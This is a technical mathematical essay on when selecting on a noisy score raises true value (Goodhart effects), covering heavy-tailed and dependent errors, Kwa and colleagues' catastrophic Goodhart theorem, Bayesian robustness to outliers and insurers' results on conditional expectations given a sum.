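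Their theorem also conditions on a large total loss in a second portfolio of hedges, and the strength of the dependence between each loss and its hedge does not affect the limit. But the losses within one portfolio are independent of each other, so the result does not cover an error that depends on value.

In a simulation with three inverse Gaussian losses, Chen and colleagues' formula for the second moment fits when the threshold for the total is between 4.8 and 5.2. It is too low below that range and too high above it. They attribute the misfit to the rarity of large losses and suggest a larger sample. But the formula relies on one loss making up nearly all of the total, and at totals this small several losses often contribute substantially, so a larger sample would probably not fix the misfit.

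## Heavy-tailed error, lighter-tailed value

If value is normal and error is exponential with rate λ, selecting for high scores raises average value by at most λ · Var(V). A subexponential error has no fixed rate. As x grows, the fraction of errors above x that also exceed x + 1 approaches 100%, so the error's decay rate near the selection threshold falls towards zero as the threshold rises, and so does the gain in average value.

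### A normal value and a power-law error

Let value be standard normal and let error have the density 2/(π(1 + x²)²). This is Student's t distribution with three degrees of freedom, rescaled to variance 1, and its tail index is 3. Value and error then have the same variance, so if both were normal, each would account for half of every score on average.

An answer that scores 10 may be an outstanding answer with no error, which has weight f_V(10) · f_X(0), or about 5 × 10⁻²³, or an average answer with an error of 10, which has weight f_V(0) · f_X(10), or about 2.5 × 10⁻⁵. The second explanation is 5 × 10¹⁷ times as likely. At a score of 3, the corresponding weights are 0.0028 and 0.0025, so the two explanations are about equally likely.

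The most likely split lies between these extremes, where the costs of value and error have equal slopes. The cost of value is v²/2, with slope v. The cost of error is 2 log(1 + x²), with slope 4x/(1 + x²), so the most likely value is

v = 4x/(1 + x²).

The right-hand side rises to 2 at an error of 1 and then falls back towards zero. The most likely value therefore rises to 2 at a score of 3, then drops to 1.3 at 4, 0.9 at 5 and 0.4 at 10. Beyond an error of 1, each further point of error reduces the error's probability density by a smaller factor than the one before.

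For the average value at a high score, compare the density of the error an answer needs with the density of an error of u. When v is small next to u,

f_X(u − v) / f_X(u) ≈ (1 − v/u)⁻⁴ ≈ 1 + 4v/u.

Bayes' rule multiplies the normal density of value by this factor. The term 4v/u averages to zero, so the total weight stays at 1, and the new mean is

E[V | U = u] ≈ E[V · (1 + 4V/u)] = 4 · Var(V)/u = 4/u.

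Above a bar, the tail function replaces the density. It falls like x⁻³ instead of x⁻⁴, so the factor is about 1 + 3v/t and

E[V | U ≥ t] ≈ 3/t.

For an error with tail index a and a value with mean zero, the two results are (a + 1) · Var(V)/u and a · Var(V)/t.

| Score or bar | Average value at this score | Average value above this bar | Average value at this score with normal error |
|---|---|---|---|
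| 1 | 0.67 | 1.06 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 1.24 | 1.37 | 1.0 |
| 3 | 1.51 | 1.33 | 1.5 |
| 4 | 1.34 | 0.99 | 2.0 |
| 5 | 1.00 | 0.71 | 2.5 |
| 10 | 0.42 | 0.31 | 5.0 |
| 20 | 0.20 | 0.15 | 10.0 |
| 100 | 0.04 | 0.03 | 50.0 |

Up to a score of about 3, the power-law error does less harm than a normal error of the same variance. About 82% of its draws lie within 1 of zero, compared with 68% for the normal error, because a few huge errors account for much of its variance. Someone who compared the two graders on ordinary answers would therefore prefer the one with power-law error, even though it fails at high scores.

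An exact formula shows why the gain rises and then falls. For a standard normal value, v · f_V(v) is minus the derivative of f_V(v). Integrating by parts therefore turns ∫ v f_V(v) P(X ≥ t − v) dv into the density of the score at t, and so

E[V | U ≥ t] = f_U(t) / P(U ≥ t).

The right-hand side is the rate at which passing answers drop out as the bar rises. In the middle of the distribution, scores thin out faster as the bar rises, much as normally distributed scores do, and the gain increases. Far out, the scores follow the error's power law and thin out more slowly, so the gain falls. It peaks at 1.40, when the bar is about 2.4.

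The decline also means that an answer scoring 12 is better than one scoring 10 only about 48% of the time. Efron's theorem, under which expected value never falls as the score rises, does not apply here because the log density of this error is concave only between −1 and 1.

When value is more widely distributed, average value starts to fall at a higher score. If value has a standard deviation of 2, "all value" and "all error" are equally likely explanations at a score of about 8 instead of 3. Average value is 4.5 at a score of 6, 3.9 at 8 and 2.3 at 10. At a score of 8, no part of the range from 1 to 8 is much more likely than the rest, so few individual answers have a value close to the average of 3.9.

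### Theorem 5

Kwa and colleagues prove that the gain disappears for a large class of distributions. Their Theorem 5 assumes that value and error are independent and that

- value has a finite mean,
- error is subexponential, and
- t^p · P(V > t) / P(X > t) → 0 for some p above 1.

Then E[V | U ≥ t] → E[V] as t grows. This outcome is called catastrophic Goodhart. The third condition allows value to be heavy-tailed, as long as its tail is lighter than the error's by somewhat more than a factor of t. *Catastrophic Regressional Goodhart* explains that if increasing error takes relatively little selection pressure, and increasing value takes ever more by comparison, then very strong selection on their sum will not raise value even slightly.

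The proof compares each answer's chance of passing with that of an answer of value zero:

Q(v) = P(X > t − v) / P(X > t).

The average value above the bar is ∫ v f_V(v) Q(v) dv divided by ∫ f_V(v) Q(v) dv, which would equal E[V] if Q were 1 everywhere. Kwa and colleagues split the range of v into four regions using a margin h(t) that grows without limit, but slowly enough that P(X > t − h(t)) / P(X > t) tends to 1. Such a margin exists for every subexponential error. For the power-law error above, h(t) = √t works.

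**Very poor answers, with v below −h(t),** need an error even larger than t, so Q is below 1 and selection makes them rarer. Even before selection, they contributed little to the average, because value has a finite mean and the region moves further out as t grows.

For **ordinary answers, with v between −h(t) and h(t)**, Q is close to 1 because the tail of the error is so flat near t that an answer's own value barely changes its chance of passing. At a bar of 10,000 with a margin of 100, the power-law example gives Q between 0.97 and 1.03. As t grows, this region comes to contain nearly all passing answers, in nearly their original proportions, so it contributes E[V].

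A good answer with value v between h(t) and t − h(t) still needs a large error to pass, so both terms must exceed h(t). For two independent copies of a subexponential error, the chance that both exceed h(t) and their sum exceeds t is negligible relative to P(X > t). This combination is even rarer for value and error, because value has a lighter tail than error.

**Answers good enough to pass almost unaided, with v above t − h(t).** Q can be enormous here, but never more than 1/P(X > t). It is therefore enough that the total value in this region is negligible relative to P(X > t). Up to the small margin, that total is

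∫ v f_V(v) dv from t to ∞ = t · P(V > t) + ∫ P(V > s) ds from t to ∞.

The third condition makes both terms small enough. It includes the factor t^p, with p above 1, because even a rare answer contributes to the average in proportion to its value t.

Splitting the denominator into the same regions shows that it tends to 1, which completes the proof. Kwa and colleagues' diagram uses a bar of 25 and a margin of 4. With those figures, fewer than one in 10,000 passing answers in the power-law example fall outside the second region. Q still rises with value there, so an answer of value 4 is 1.7 times as likely to pass as one of value 0, and an answer of value −4 is 0.64 times as likely. This slope produces the gain of 3/25, or 0.12.

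The published argument for the third region has a gap. It replaces v by its upper limit t and then assumes that t · P(V > z)/P(X > z) stays bounded for every z above h(t). If the error's tail is e^(−√x) and the value's tail is lighter by a factor of x^1.5, h(t) must grow more slowly than √t, and this quantity grows at least as fast as t^(1/4). The theorem still holds, because one can keep v inside the integral and work with v · f_V(v). The calculation for the fourth region shows that the tail of this function is negligible relative to the error's, and the comparison with two copies of the error then gives the required bound.

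The theorem doesn't give the rate at which the gain disappears. For a normal value, the rate follows from the exact formula, because at a high bar the scores thin out at the same rate as the errors. If both value and error have variance 1 and the error has tail index 3, the gain is 0.03 at a bar of 100 and 0.0003 at 10,000. If the error has tail e^(−√x), the gain at a bar of t is about 1/(2√t), which is 0.05 at 100 and 0.005 at 10,000.

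Kwa and colleagues saw the rise and fall in the synthetic test mentioned earlier, which keeps the highest-scoring of N draws. Value had a standard deviation of 2 and followed either a normal distribution or Student's t with ten degrees of freedom. Error had a standard deviation of 1 and was either lognormal or Student's t with three or five degrees of freedom. In five of the six combinations, value rose at first and began to fall when N was around 100 to 1,000. One of these five, which pairs normal value with Student's t error with three degrees of freedom, is the wider version of the example above. For the sixth combination, they report a peak near N = 100,000, but the largest N they describe is 65,536, so the evidence for a decline there is weak. When error followed a Lévy distribution, whose tail index is only ½, value never rose clearly above zero.

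### The principle of a single big jump

The argument for the third region applies a general rule about heavy-tailed sums. *The principle of a single big jump* (Foss, Konstantopoulos and Zachary, 2005) describes it as folklore that a random walk with heavy-tailed steps reaches a very high level essentially because of one very large step. Suppose each step lowers the walk by a on average. To exceed a high level y, the walk typically follows its ordinary downward path until some step n, then makes one jump of more than y + na. Adding the probabilities of such a jump over all n gives the correct chance of ever exceeding y, in the limit of large y.

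Apart from the jump, the walk behaves as usual, and so does the value of a high-scoring answer. *Conditional Distribution of Heavy Tailed Random Variables on Large Deviations* (Armendáriz and Loulakis, 2009) proves a precise version for independent subexponential terms with the same distribution. When their sum exceeds a high level x, the largest term behaves like a single term known to exceed x. The others keep their original distribution and remain independent of each other and of the largest. In the light-tailed case, conditioning on a high sum changes the distribution of every term through the exponential tilting described in the earlier sections.

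The result also holds for value and error, even though their distributions differ. Under the conditions of Theorem 5, P(U ≥ t) and P(X ≥ t) become equal in the limit. An error above t also nearly always produces a score above t, because it usually exceeds t by far more than an ordinary value could subtract, so the two events almost coincide. In the power-law example, the error alone clears the bar in 85% of the answers that pass a bar of 10, and in about 99% of those that pass a bar of 100. Selecting on the score thus becomes the same as selecting on the error, with the value drawn at random.

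Armendáriz and Loulakis find that when the sum lies in a narrow interval instead of above a bar, the smaller terms still keep their original distribution, but the largest is almost determined by the others. Among answers that score almost exactly 100, the error is therefore about 100 minus an ordinary value, so each extra point of value means about one point less error. Among answers that score above 100, the error is often tens of points larger than needed to reach the bar, and its size is almost unrelated to the value. The result for narrow intervals also requires a more regular error distribution, because a distribution with a subexponential tail can have a density with bumps and gaps.

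The principle also covers errors with several sources. Pinelis (2021), in *Large Deviations Of Sums Mainly Due To Just One Summand*, considers n independent symmetric terms whose densities fall like a power law with tail index α below 2. If their sum exceeds a high level x, then with probability close to 1 exactly one term exceeds x, and the others are small relative to x, both individually and in total. This holds even if n grows, provided that n stays much smaller than x^α, which is equivalent to a sum above x being rare. In the earlier example of a grader with nine sources of light-tailed error, every source contributed about equally to a high score, but if the nine sources are heavy-tailed, one of them contributes nearly all of it.

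### When value has the heavy tail

Theorem 5 treats value and error only as two independent terms, so they can swap roles. If value is subexponential and the error's tail is sufficiently lighter, the average error of passing answers returns to its average across all answers, and the rest of the score comes from value.

If the same two distributions are exchanged, so that value follows a power law and error is standard normal, the average error at a score u is about 4/u and the average value is about u − 4/u. The average value is 9.6 for answers that score 10 and 99.96 for answers that score 100. The error has a standard deviation of about 1 at both scores. An answer that scores 12 has a higher value than one that scores 10 about 92% of the time, compared with 48% before the exchange.

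Low scores deserve less trust. Average value is only 0.76 at a score of 2 (38% of the score) and 1.5 at a score of 3, because most values lie close to zero and a normal error easily produces such scores. Value's share rises to 80% at a score of 5 and 96% at 10. A funder who believes that a few charities do vastly more good than the rest, and whose estimates have normal errors, should therefore discount moderately good estimates heavily and extreme ones hardly at all. This advice depends on the errors being normal. If a misplaced decimal point can multiply an estimate by ten, the error may have the heavier tail.

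### Conflict resolution in Bayesian statistics

Theorem 5 and the exchanged case match what Bayesian statisticians call conflict resolution, the rule that when the prior and an observation disagree strongly enough, the posterior discounts the source with the heavier tail. Bruno de Finetti described the idea in 1961, Dennis Lindley gave a first analysis in 1968, and Philip Dawid, Bruce Hill and Anthony O'Hagan developed a formal theory in the 1970s. The mechanism is the same as in the second region of Theorem 5's proof. If the noise has a power-law density, f_X(u − v)/f_X(u) tends to 1 for every fixed v, so the observation fits all plausible values equally well and the posterior returns to the prior. *Modelling conflicting information using subexponential distributions and related classes* (Andrade and Omey, 2012) models conflict with the class of distributions that Theorem 5 assumes for the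 error.

Alain Desgagné's *Robustness to outliers in location-scale parameter model using log-regularly varying distributions* distinguishes two degrees of protection against outliers. Under whole robustness, an outlier's influence fades to nothing as the outlier moves away. Under partial robustness, the influence stays limited but does not disappear. His example of partial robustness is the Laplace distribution, which has exponential tails on both sides and whose centre is best estimated by the sample median. If four observations that move off towards infinity together are added to 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50, the median of all nine is 50 however far the four go, whereas a wholly robust estimate would be around 30. Similarly, when error is exponential, a high score raises expected value by an amount that stays fixed as the score rises.

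Desgagné also finds that as an observation moves away from the others, it pulls the estimate further with it until it reaches a threshold, after which its influence begins to fade. In the power-law example, the threshold is a score of about 3.1, where the average value at an exact score peaks at 1.5.

Most of the early theory concerned simple models, and O'Hagan and Pericchi complained in their 2012 review that the proofs fell far short of the complexity of models in routine use. Later work extended the theory to linear regression with outliers. *Simple proof of robustness for Bayesian heavy-tailed linear regression models* (Gagnon, 2025) gives a much shorter proof than earlier papers, for errors with power-law or heavier tails. It assumes a standard prior in which the coefficients are normal given the scale of the errors. The proof shows that as the outliers move farther away, the posterior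 converges to a limit that does not depend on their positions.

The proof resembles that of Theorem 5. Gagnon divides the lines into those that stay far from the outliers and those that pass near them. The outliers fit every line in the first group about equally well. Lines in the second group need such extreme coefficients that the light-tailed prior makes them negligible. Gagnon calls a distribution "sub-exponential" if its tails are no heavier than exponential, which is nearly the opposite of what "subexponential" means in Theorem 5.

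With power-law errors, an extreme outlier loses its influence on the fitted line but still affects the estimate of the errors' scale σ, which is also unknown in these models. Each outlier multiplies the posterior by σ^α, where α is the tail index, and this favors larger values of σ. With too many outliers, this effect outweighs the evidence from the ordinary observations. Gagnon's theorem therefore requires outliers to make up less than 1/(α + 1) of the data, or less than a quarter when α is 3.

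Gagnon tested the limit on 20 points scattered around a line with slope 1. When he moved the last point upwards, the estimated slope followed it in a model with normal errors, but in models with Student's t errors the point eventually lost its influence. He then moved three points, or 15% of the data. With ten degrees of freedom, the theorem holds only for up to about 9% outliers, and the slope rose much as it did in the normal model. When there are no outliers, the Student's t models give less precise estimates than the normal model.

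These results suggest that grading can benefit from several independent scores of the same answer. If the graders' errors are heavy-tailed and one score is far higher than the others, a suitable model will discard it and use the rest. If the high score is the only one, the model can only fall back on the prior, under which the answer is probably ordinary.

The exchanged case also has a counterpart in regression. Gagnon (2023), in *Robustness against conflicting prior information in regression*, trusts the data and gives the prior the heavy tails, so that a mistaken prior loses its influence. He shows how the normal model fails with an example in which the prior for a coefficient is centred on 0 and 100 observations point to 2. If the noise has a standard deviation of 1, the prior's standard deviation is 0.2 and that of the estimate from the data is 0.1. The normal model then gives 1.6, which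 neither source supports, since it is eight standard deviations from the prior's centre and four from the estimate. With a sufficiently heavy-tailed prior, the posterior lies almost exactly at the estimate from the data.

A prior that is far too narrow can dominate the data even if it has a heavy tail. Gagnon shows that if the estimate stays fixed while the scale of a Student's t prior shrinks towards zero, the prior concentrates at a single point and the data stop affecting the result. Similarly, when value has a heavier tail than error, it accounts for most of a high enough score, but any given score is mostly error if the value distribution is narrow enough. For example, if the power-law value is shrunk to a hundredth of its width and the error is standard normal, an answer that scores 3 is almost certainly an ordinary answer with a large error.

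## Two heavy tails: the typical case and the average

A few charities may do vastly more good than the rest, while a few of a funder's estimates are wildly wrong. Value and error then both have heavy tails. Suppose that both follow power laws at high levels:

P(V > t) ≈ c_V · t^(−a) and P(X > t) ≈ c_X · t^(−b).

Here a and b are the tail indices, and the constants c_V and c_X depend on how wide the two distributions are. Value and error are still independent, and both indices are above 1, so both means are finite.

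A score can clear a high bar because value is huge or because error is. It could also combine two fairly large terms, but that is much rarer. Foss and colleagues prove the general rule for independent subexponential terms: the chance that their sum exceeds t approaches the sum of the chances that each term exceeds t alone. The chance of clearing the bar is therefore about c_V t^(−a) + c_X t^(−b), and value accounts for the first part. Among the scores that pass,

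P(value is the large term) ≈ c_V t^(−a) / (c_V t^(−a) + c_X t^(−b)).

### Equal tail indices

If a = b, the powers of t cancel, and the chance that value is the large term is c_V/(c_V + c_X) at every high bar. Suppose value has the same shape of distribution as error but half its scale. Halving the scale of a power law with index a divides its constant by 2^a, so with index 3, c_V is an eighth of c_X and value is the large term in 1 case in 9.

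On average, value then makes up a ninth of a high score, which resembles the proportional split between two light tails. With index 2 the averages match exactly, because value is the large term in 1 case in 5, and two normal terms with the same ratio of widths also give value a fifth of the score. If the normal terms have standard deviations of 1 and 2, answers that score 90 have an average value of about 18 in both cases. With normal terms, nearly all of these answers have a value between 16 and 20, whereas with power laws four in five have an ordinary value and one in five has a value of nearly 90.

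Expected value is therefore a poor guide to which of two answers is better. With index 3 and value at half the error's scale, an answer that scores 200 has twice the expected value of one that scores 100. But in 64 of 81 such pairs, neither answer has a large value, and each is equally likely to be better. Across all such pairs, the higher-scoring answer is better only 51% of the time.

A second, independent grading would tell the two kinds of answer apart. An answer with a large value would score about as high again, while an answer with a large first error would almost always drop back to an ordinary score. If value and error were both normally distributed, all the second scores would be moderately high. The average of the second scores alone could not distinguish the heavy-tailed case from the normal one.

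How high a score must be before the split is this lopsided depends on the index. For two identical power-law terms, Lehtomaa shows that the density of one term's share y of a fixed sum is proportional to

y^(−a−1) · (1 − y)^(−a−1),

as long as both terms lie in the power-law range. This curve has the same shape at every sum. A higher sum only lets it extend closer to 0 and 1, where it is highest, and the probability piles up there. If both terms follow a Pareto distribution that starts at 1 and has index 3, the chance of a share between 10% and 90% is 18% at a sum of 20, 1.4% at 50 and 0.2% at 100. Only about one pair in 3,000 has a sum above 20, so mixed cases are still fairly common at scores that most selectors would call extreme.

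### When error has the heavier tail

If a is larger than b, the chance that value is the large term falls towards zero like t^(−(a−b)) as t grows. Error then accounts for the excess in nearly every case, so the typical passing answer has an ordinary value.

The average can behave differently, because the rare exceptions become larger as the bar rises. A value that clears the bar t by itself averages a·t/(a − 1). Multiplying this by the chance of such a value gives the amount that the exceptions add to the average:

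(a/(a − 1)) · (c_V/c_X) · t^(1+b−a).

This grows without limit if a − b is below 1, stays constant if a − b equals 1, and shrinks to zero if a − b is above 1. The table gives the amount for b = 1.5 and equal constants, with the chance of a large value in brackets.

| Index of value | Bar of 100 | Bar of 10,000 | Bar of 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| a = 2 | 18 (1 in 11) | 198 (1 in 101) | 1,998 (1 in 1,001) |
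| a = 2.5 | 1.65 (1 in 101) | 1.67 (1 in 10,001) | 1.67 (1 in a million) |
| a = 3 | 0.15 (1 in 1,001) | 0.015 (1 in a million) | 0.0015 (1 in a billion) |

Suppose a = 2, the bar is 10,000, and both distributions are Pareto and start at 1. About 1% of the passing answers then have a huge value, 20,000 on average, which adds about 200 to the mean. The median value is still about 1.4, the same as before selection, and almost no passing answer has a value near 200.

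Whether the average or the typical case matters more depends on how many options the selector keeps. Someone who keeps one passing answer will get an ordinary one 99% of the time. A funder who backs 100 charities that pass a bar with the same odds has a 63% chance of backing at least one that is as good as its estimate.

Simulations can easily miss the rare answers that pass because of their value. Only about one answer in a million passes the threshold of 10,000, and about one in a hundred million does so because of its value. A simulation with ten million draws would produce about ten passing answers, and nine times out of ten none of them would have a large value. Their average value would then be close to 2, the mean before selection, and the experimenter would conclude that selection does not raise the average.

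For the average to keep growing, the power law for value must also continue as far as the bar. If no value can exceed 1,000 in this example, no answer can clear a bar of 10,000 on value alone, and the average falls from about 200 to about 2. Few real quantities follow a power law indefinitely, so growth in the average is less certain than the formula suggests.

Kwa and colleagues' theorem on heavy-tailed error requires t^p · P(V > t)/P(X > t) to approach zero as t grows, for some p above 1. For power laws, this expression is proportional to t^(p−(a−b)), so the condition is equivalent to a − b > 1. If the theorem only required value to have the lighter tail, it would allow cases such as a = 2 and b = 1.5, where the average grows without limit and the theorem's conclusion is false.

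The same formulas hold when value and error swap roles. If value has index 1.5 and error has index 2, nearly all of the score is value in about 99% of the answers above 10,000. The average error across all answers above 10,000 is still about 200 and keeps growing as the cutoff rises, but it is less than 1% of their average score of 30,000.

### Where the heavier tail takes over

Even when error has the heavier tail, value can be the usual large term at moderate scores. The two explanations are equally likely at a bar of

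t* = (c_V/c_X)^(1/(a−b)).

El-Mhamdi and Hoang plot a case of this kind, with a tail index of 6 for value and 2.5 for error. They intend the error's standard deviation to be 1/256 of the value's, but their formula for the error's scale inverts a factor, which makes the ratio about 1/7. With that scale and their value distribution, which starts at 1, t* is about 14, and roughly one score in five million exceeds it. This fits their report that selection began to harm value only when it kept about one answer in four million. With the intended ratio of 1/256, t* would be about 190.

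If the indices differ only slightly, the crossover t* can be far larger than any realistic score. For example, if c_V is ten times c_X and the indices differ by 0.1, t* is ten billion. Over any realistic range of scores, the two tails then behave almost as if their indices were equal.

Tail indices are hard to measure accurately. Klar analyses 2,167 large fire insurance claims from Denmark, a standard dataset for heavy tails. His new plot gives an index between 1.1 and 1.8, depending on the threshold, and an earlier analysis he cites gives estimates from 1.4 to 2.0. A funder who knew the indices of value and error only this roughly might be unable to tell whether they differ by more than 1. The funder would also have to estimate the two indices separately, but an ordinary score shows only the sum of value and error.

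### What insurers found about exact totals

Actuaries study the same average to divide a pool's losses among its members. Suppose two people insure each other and, once the total loss is known, each pays the expected size of their own loss given that total. If one person's payment falls as the total rises, that person can pay less by exaggerating their loss. Denuit, Ortega-Jiménez and Robert (2025), in *Conditional expectations given the sum of independent random variables*, work out when a payment falls in this way for losses with power-law densities. Their indices are the exponents of the densities, which are 1 higher than the tail indices, so the difference between two losses is the same with either kind of index.

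Their method explains why the boundary lies at a difference of 1. Let Ṽ be the size-biased version of value, whose density is v · f_V(v)/E[V], so that an answer with twice the value counts twice as much. For positive value and error,

E[V | U = u] = E[V] · f_(Ṽ+X)(u) / f_(V+X)(u).

The factor v lowers the tail index of value from a to a − 1. If a − 1 is above b, error has the heavier tail in both the numerator and the denominator. Both densities then approach the density of error, so their ratio tends to 1 and the average value returns to E[V]. If a − 1 is below b, the size-biased value has a heavier tail than error, and the ratio grows without limit.

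At an exact score u, the exceptions add (a/b) · (c_V/c_X) · u^(1+b−a). The power of u is the same as for a bar, but the factor a/b replaces a/(a − 1). With a = 2 and b = 1.5, rare large values add about 133 for answers that score exactly 10,000 and 200 for all answers above 10,000. The second figure is larger because that group includes much higher scores.

Denuit and colleagues prove that when the tail indices differ by more than 1, the average value at a given score must fall somewhere as the score rises. Both terms are positive in their model, so this average is zero when the score is zero, and it approaches E[V] as the score grows. If it rose all the way, it would stay below E[V] at every score. But its average over all scores must equal E[V], so it must exceed E[V] at some scores and then come back down. In their numerical example, with tail indices of 4 and 1, the decline begins at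 the 91st percentile of scores, so about 9% of scores lie above that point.

If the difference between the tail indices is below 1, the average eventually grows without limit, but it may not rise steadily. Denuit and colleagues find that it falls over a range of central values when the indices are 7 and 6.8, but rises over the whole range they plot when the indices are 3.5 and 3.

When the tail indices differ by exactly 1, factors too weak to change the index determine the outcome. Denuit and colleagues use the log-gamma distribution, whose density is a power law multiplied by a power of log x. If the logarithmic factor is stronger for error, average value returns to E[V]. If the two factors are equally strong, it tends to 2E[V], and if the factor is stronger for value, it grows without limit. Kwa and colleagues' condition is slightly stronger than necessary, because in the first case no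 p above 1 satisfies it, yet average value still returns to E[V].

Denuit and colleagues also show that the average value at an exact score cannot converge to anything below E[V] as the score rises, provided that the density of error is bounded and eventually decreasing, and the density of value becomes negligible relative to that of the score. A very high score may therefore be no evidence of high value, but if value and error are independent, it is not evidence of below-average value.

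### The correlation among top scores

El-Mhamdi and Hoang's own Theorem 5 gives the correlation between score and value among passing answers when both terms follow power laws. The exponents γ for value and β for error belong to the densities, so γ = a + 1 and β = b + 1, and both must exceed 3 for the variances to be finite. As the bar rises, the theorem gives three outcomes:

- If γ is below β, the correlation tends to 1.
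- If γ − β is between 0 and 2, it tends to zero and has the sign of −C, where C is a constant that the theorem declares positive.
- If γ − β is above 2, it tends to zero from below.

Read literally, the theorem makes the correlation negative among top scores whenever error has the heavier tail. But the constant C, as printed, is a positive multiple of

(γ − 1)/(γ − 2) · (β − 1)/(β − 2) − (γ − 1)/(γ − 3).

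C is positive only if 1/(β − 2) is larger than 1/(γ − 3), that is, if γ − β exceeds 1. The proof covers the sign of C only in that case. When γ − β is between 0 and 1, C is negative, and the correlation approaches zero from above.

The sign changes at the same boundary as the average because the covariance of score and value depends on how expected value changes with the score. Expected value at a score u contains the term u^(1+b−a), which rises with u if a − b is below 1 and falls if it is above 1. El-Mhamdi and Hoang list the growing average in their proof for a − b between 0 and 1, but when they discuss the theorem they say only that a much heavier tail of error makes optimizing the score counterproductive.

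The theorem does not cover equal indices, for which the correlation tends to a positive limit. In the earlier case with index 3, where value is the large term 1 time in 9, that limit is about 0.17.

As with two normal terms, a high bar can raise average value a lot even when the correlation between score and value among passing answers is near zero. If value has tail index 3 and error has tail index 2.5, with equal constants, rare large values add about 150 to the average at a bar of 10,000 and about 300 at a bar of 40,000. At the lower bar, the correlation is about 0.02, so the score looks almost useless for ranking the answers that pass.

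In *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025) use both measures. They call an outcome benign if the correlation tends to zero while the average value still rises to its maximum, which is infinite for a power law. By that definition this example is benign, even though 99% of answers scoring above 10,000 are no better than ordinary ones.

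## When error depends on value

If value and error are independent, answers that score above a bar are at least as good on average as a random pick. Independence means that answers with any given error x have the same distribution of value as all answers. Within that group, a bar of t discards only answers with a value below t − x, which cannot lower the group's average value.

The guarantee covers the average value of the passing answers but not their order. El-Mhamdi and Hoang study a value that is uniform on [0, 1] and an independent power-law error. For a tail index of 4 and a bar just above 1, the correlation between score and value among passing answers tends to −1/3 as the error shrinks, so higher scores tend to go to slightly worse answers. This happens because a worse answer needs a larger error to pass, and under a power law, the larger the error needed, the more the actual error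 exceeds it on average. Even so, nearly all the passing answers are excellent, and their average value tends to 1, the maximum.

Without independence, the chance of passing depends on value in two ways. A better answer needs less error, but it may also draw its error from a different distribution. Write p(v) for the fraction of answers with value v that pass:

p(v) = P(X ≥ t − v | V = v).

The density of value among passing answers is proportional to f_V(v) · p(v), and the gain is

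E[V | U ≥ t] − E[V] = Cov(V, p(V)) / P(U ≥ t).

Selection is worse than a random pick exactly when this covariance is negative, that is, when better answers tend to pass less often. Mild dependence between value and error doesn't necessarily make it negative. If each extra point of value lowers the error by half a point and the rest of the error is independent noise, the score still rises with value and the guarantee still holds.

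### Correlated normal terms

Let value and error be jointly normal with mean zero, variances a and b, and covariance c. The average value at a score of u is then

E[V | U = u] = u · (a + c) / (a + b + 2c).

When c = 0, this is the proportional split for independent normal terms. With a = 1, b = 4 and c = −1.5, the fraction is −0.5/2 = −0.25, so average value falls by a quarter of a point for each extra point of score. About one answer in 430 scores above 4, and the average value of those answers is −1.1. Both tails are as light as in the independent case, where average value rises by a fifth of a point for each extra point of score.

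The sign changes at c = −a. Each point of value changes the average error by c/a points, here −1.5, so an answer that is one point better scores half a point lower on average. This grader's score is therefore a noisy measure of how bad an answer is. Since c cannot be below −√(ab), it can be below −a only if b is larger than a. Negative correlation thus reverses the effect of selection only when the error varies more than the value does. If the variances are swapped, so that a = 4 and b = 1, the same covariance makes average value rise by 1.25 points for each point of score, while average error falls.

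Testing on ordinary answers would reveal the harmful case, because the correlation between score and value is −0.35 over all answers and their relation follows the same straight line at every score. A grader would be more dangerous if its scores correlated well with value on ordinary answers but not on the highest-scoring ones.

### Light-tailed errors that are right on average

A grader is unbiased if its error averages zero at every level of value. An unbiased error is uncorrelated with value, so score and value are positively correlated over all answers. But Kwa and colleagues show with a counterexample that unbiasedness is too weak to replace independence, even if the error is also light-tailed at every value.

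Kwa and colleagues give an example in which value is standard normal. Answers with a value between −1 and 1 have a normal error with variance 4, and all other answers have no error. If every answer had the normal error, independently of value, the average value of answers above the bar would grow without limit as the bar rises. Kwa and colleagues state that in their example this average instead tends to 0.

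The limit is in fact 1. An answer with a value above 1 has no error to help it, so it passes only if its value is at least t, which has a probability of roughly e^(−t²/2). An answer with a value v between −1 and 1 needs an error of t − v, and the probability of that is roughly

e^(−(t−v)²/8) = e^(−t²/8) · e^(tv/4) · e^(−v²/8).

When the bar t is high, e^(−t²/8) is far larger than e^(−t²/2), so nearly all passing answers come from the interval with error. Within that interval, the factor e^(tv/4) rises more steeply with v as t grows, so the values of passing answers move towards 1, the upper end of the interval.

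| Bar | Average value, error independent of value | Average value, error only between −1 and 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.64 | 0.57 |
| 4 | 0.98 | 0.32 |
| 10 | 2.1 | 0.57 |
| 20 | 4.0 | 0.77 |
| 100 | 20.0 | 0.96 |

The correction does not affect their argument, since the gain is bounded with either limit. The dip at a bar of 4 occurs because the share of passing answers that are error-free, with a value above the bar, falls from about 17% at a bar of 2 to only 0.2% at a bar of 4.

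This grader is the same as the independent one, except that it makes no mistakes on the best and worst answers. This makes it more accurate, and its correlation with value over all answers is higher, at 0.52 instead of 0.45. But very good answers no longer get the errors that would have raised them above the bar, while mediocre answers still do.

Selection becomes harmful if the interval moves so that only answers with a value between −3 and −1 receive the error. By the same calculation, the average value of passing answers tends to −1 as the bar rises, and it is about −1.2 at a bar of 10. The error is still unbiased and light-tailed, and the correlation between score and value is 0.78 over all answers.

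### Value that falls without limit

*When is Goodhart catastrophic?* includes a harder exercise, to find an unbiased error that makes the average value of answers above the bar fall to minus infinity as the bar rises. One solution gives value v the density ½e^(−|v|) and makes the error zero when v is zero or more. When v is negative, the error is either v² − v or its negative, with equal probability. An answer with value −10 then scores either 100 or −120.

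An answer can clear a bar of t by having a value of at least t, which has probability ½e^(−t). It can also clear the bar by having a value of −√t or less and winning the coin flip, which has probability ¼e^(−√t). Among the answers that pass a bar of 100, bad ones vastly outnumber good ones, and the average value is −11.

The errors in this example become huge as value falls, but the error variance doesn't need to be large. Suppose answers with a value v of −1 or less receive an error of ±(v² − v) with probability 1/(v² − v)², and all other errors are zero. The error variance is then at most 1 at every value, and the correlation between score and value is 0.96. About one answer in a million scores above 25, and practically all of those have a value of −5 or less.

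El-Mhamdi and Hoang's Theorem 6 gives every answer exactly the same error variance, ε², as well as a mean error of zero. Value is never positive, and −V is exponential with mean 1. Half of the time the error is a fixed negative number, which keeps the mean at zero. Otherwise it follows a power law whose tail index depends on value:

3 + 1/(1 − v).

The index is 4 for the best answers, which have a value of 0, then 3.5 at a value of −1 and 3.1 at −9. Leaving out constants, the density of value among passing answers at a high bar t is proportional to

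t^(−3) · exp(v − log t / (1 − v)).

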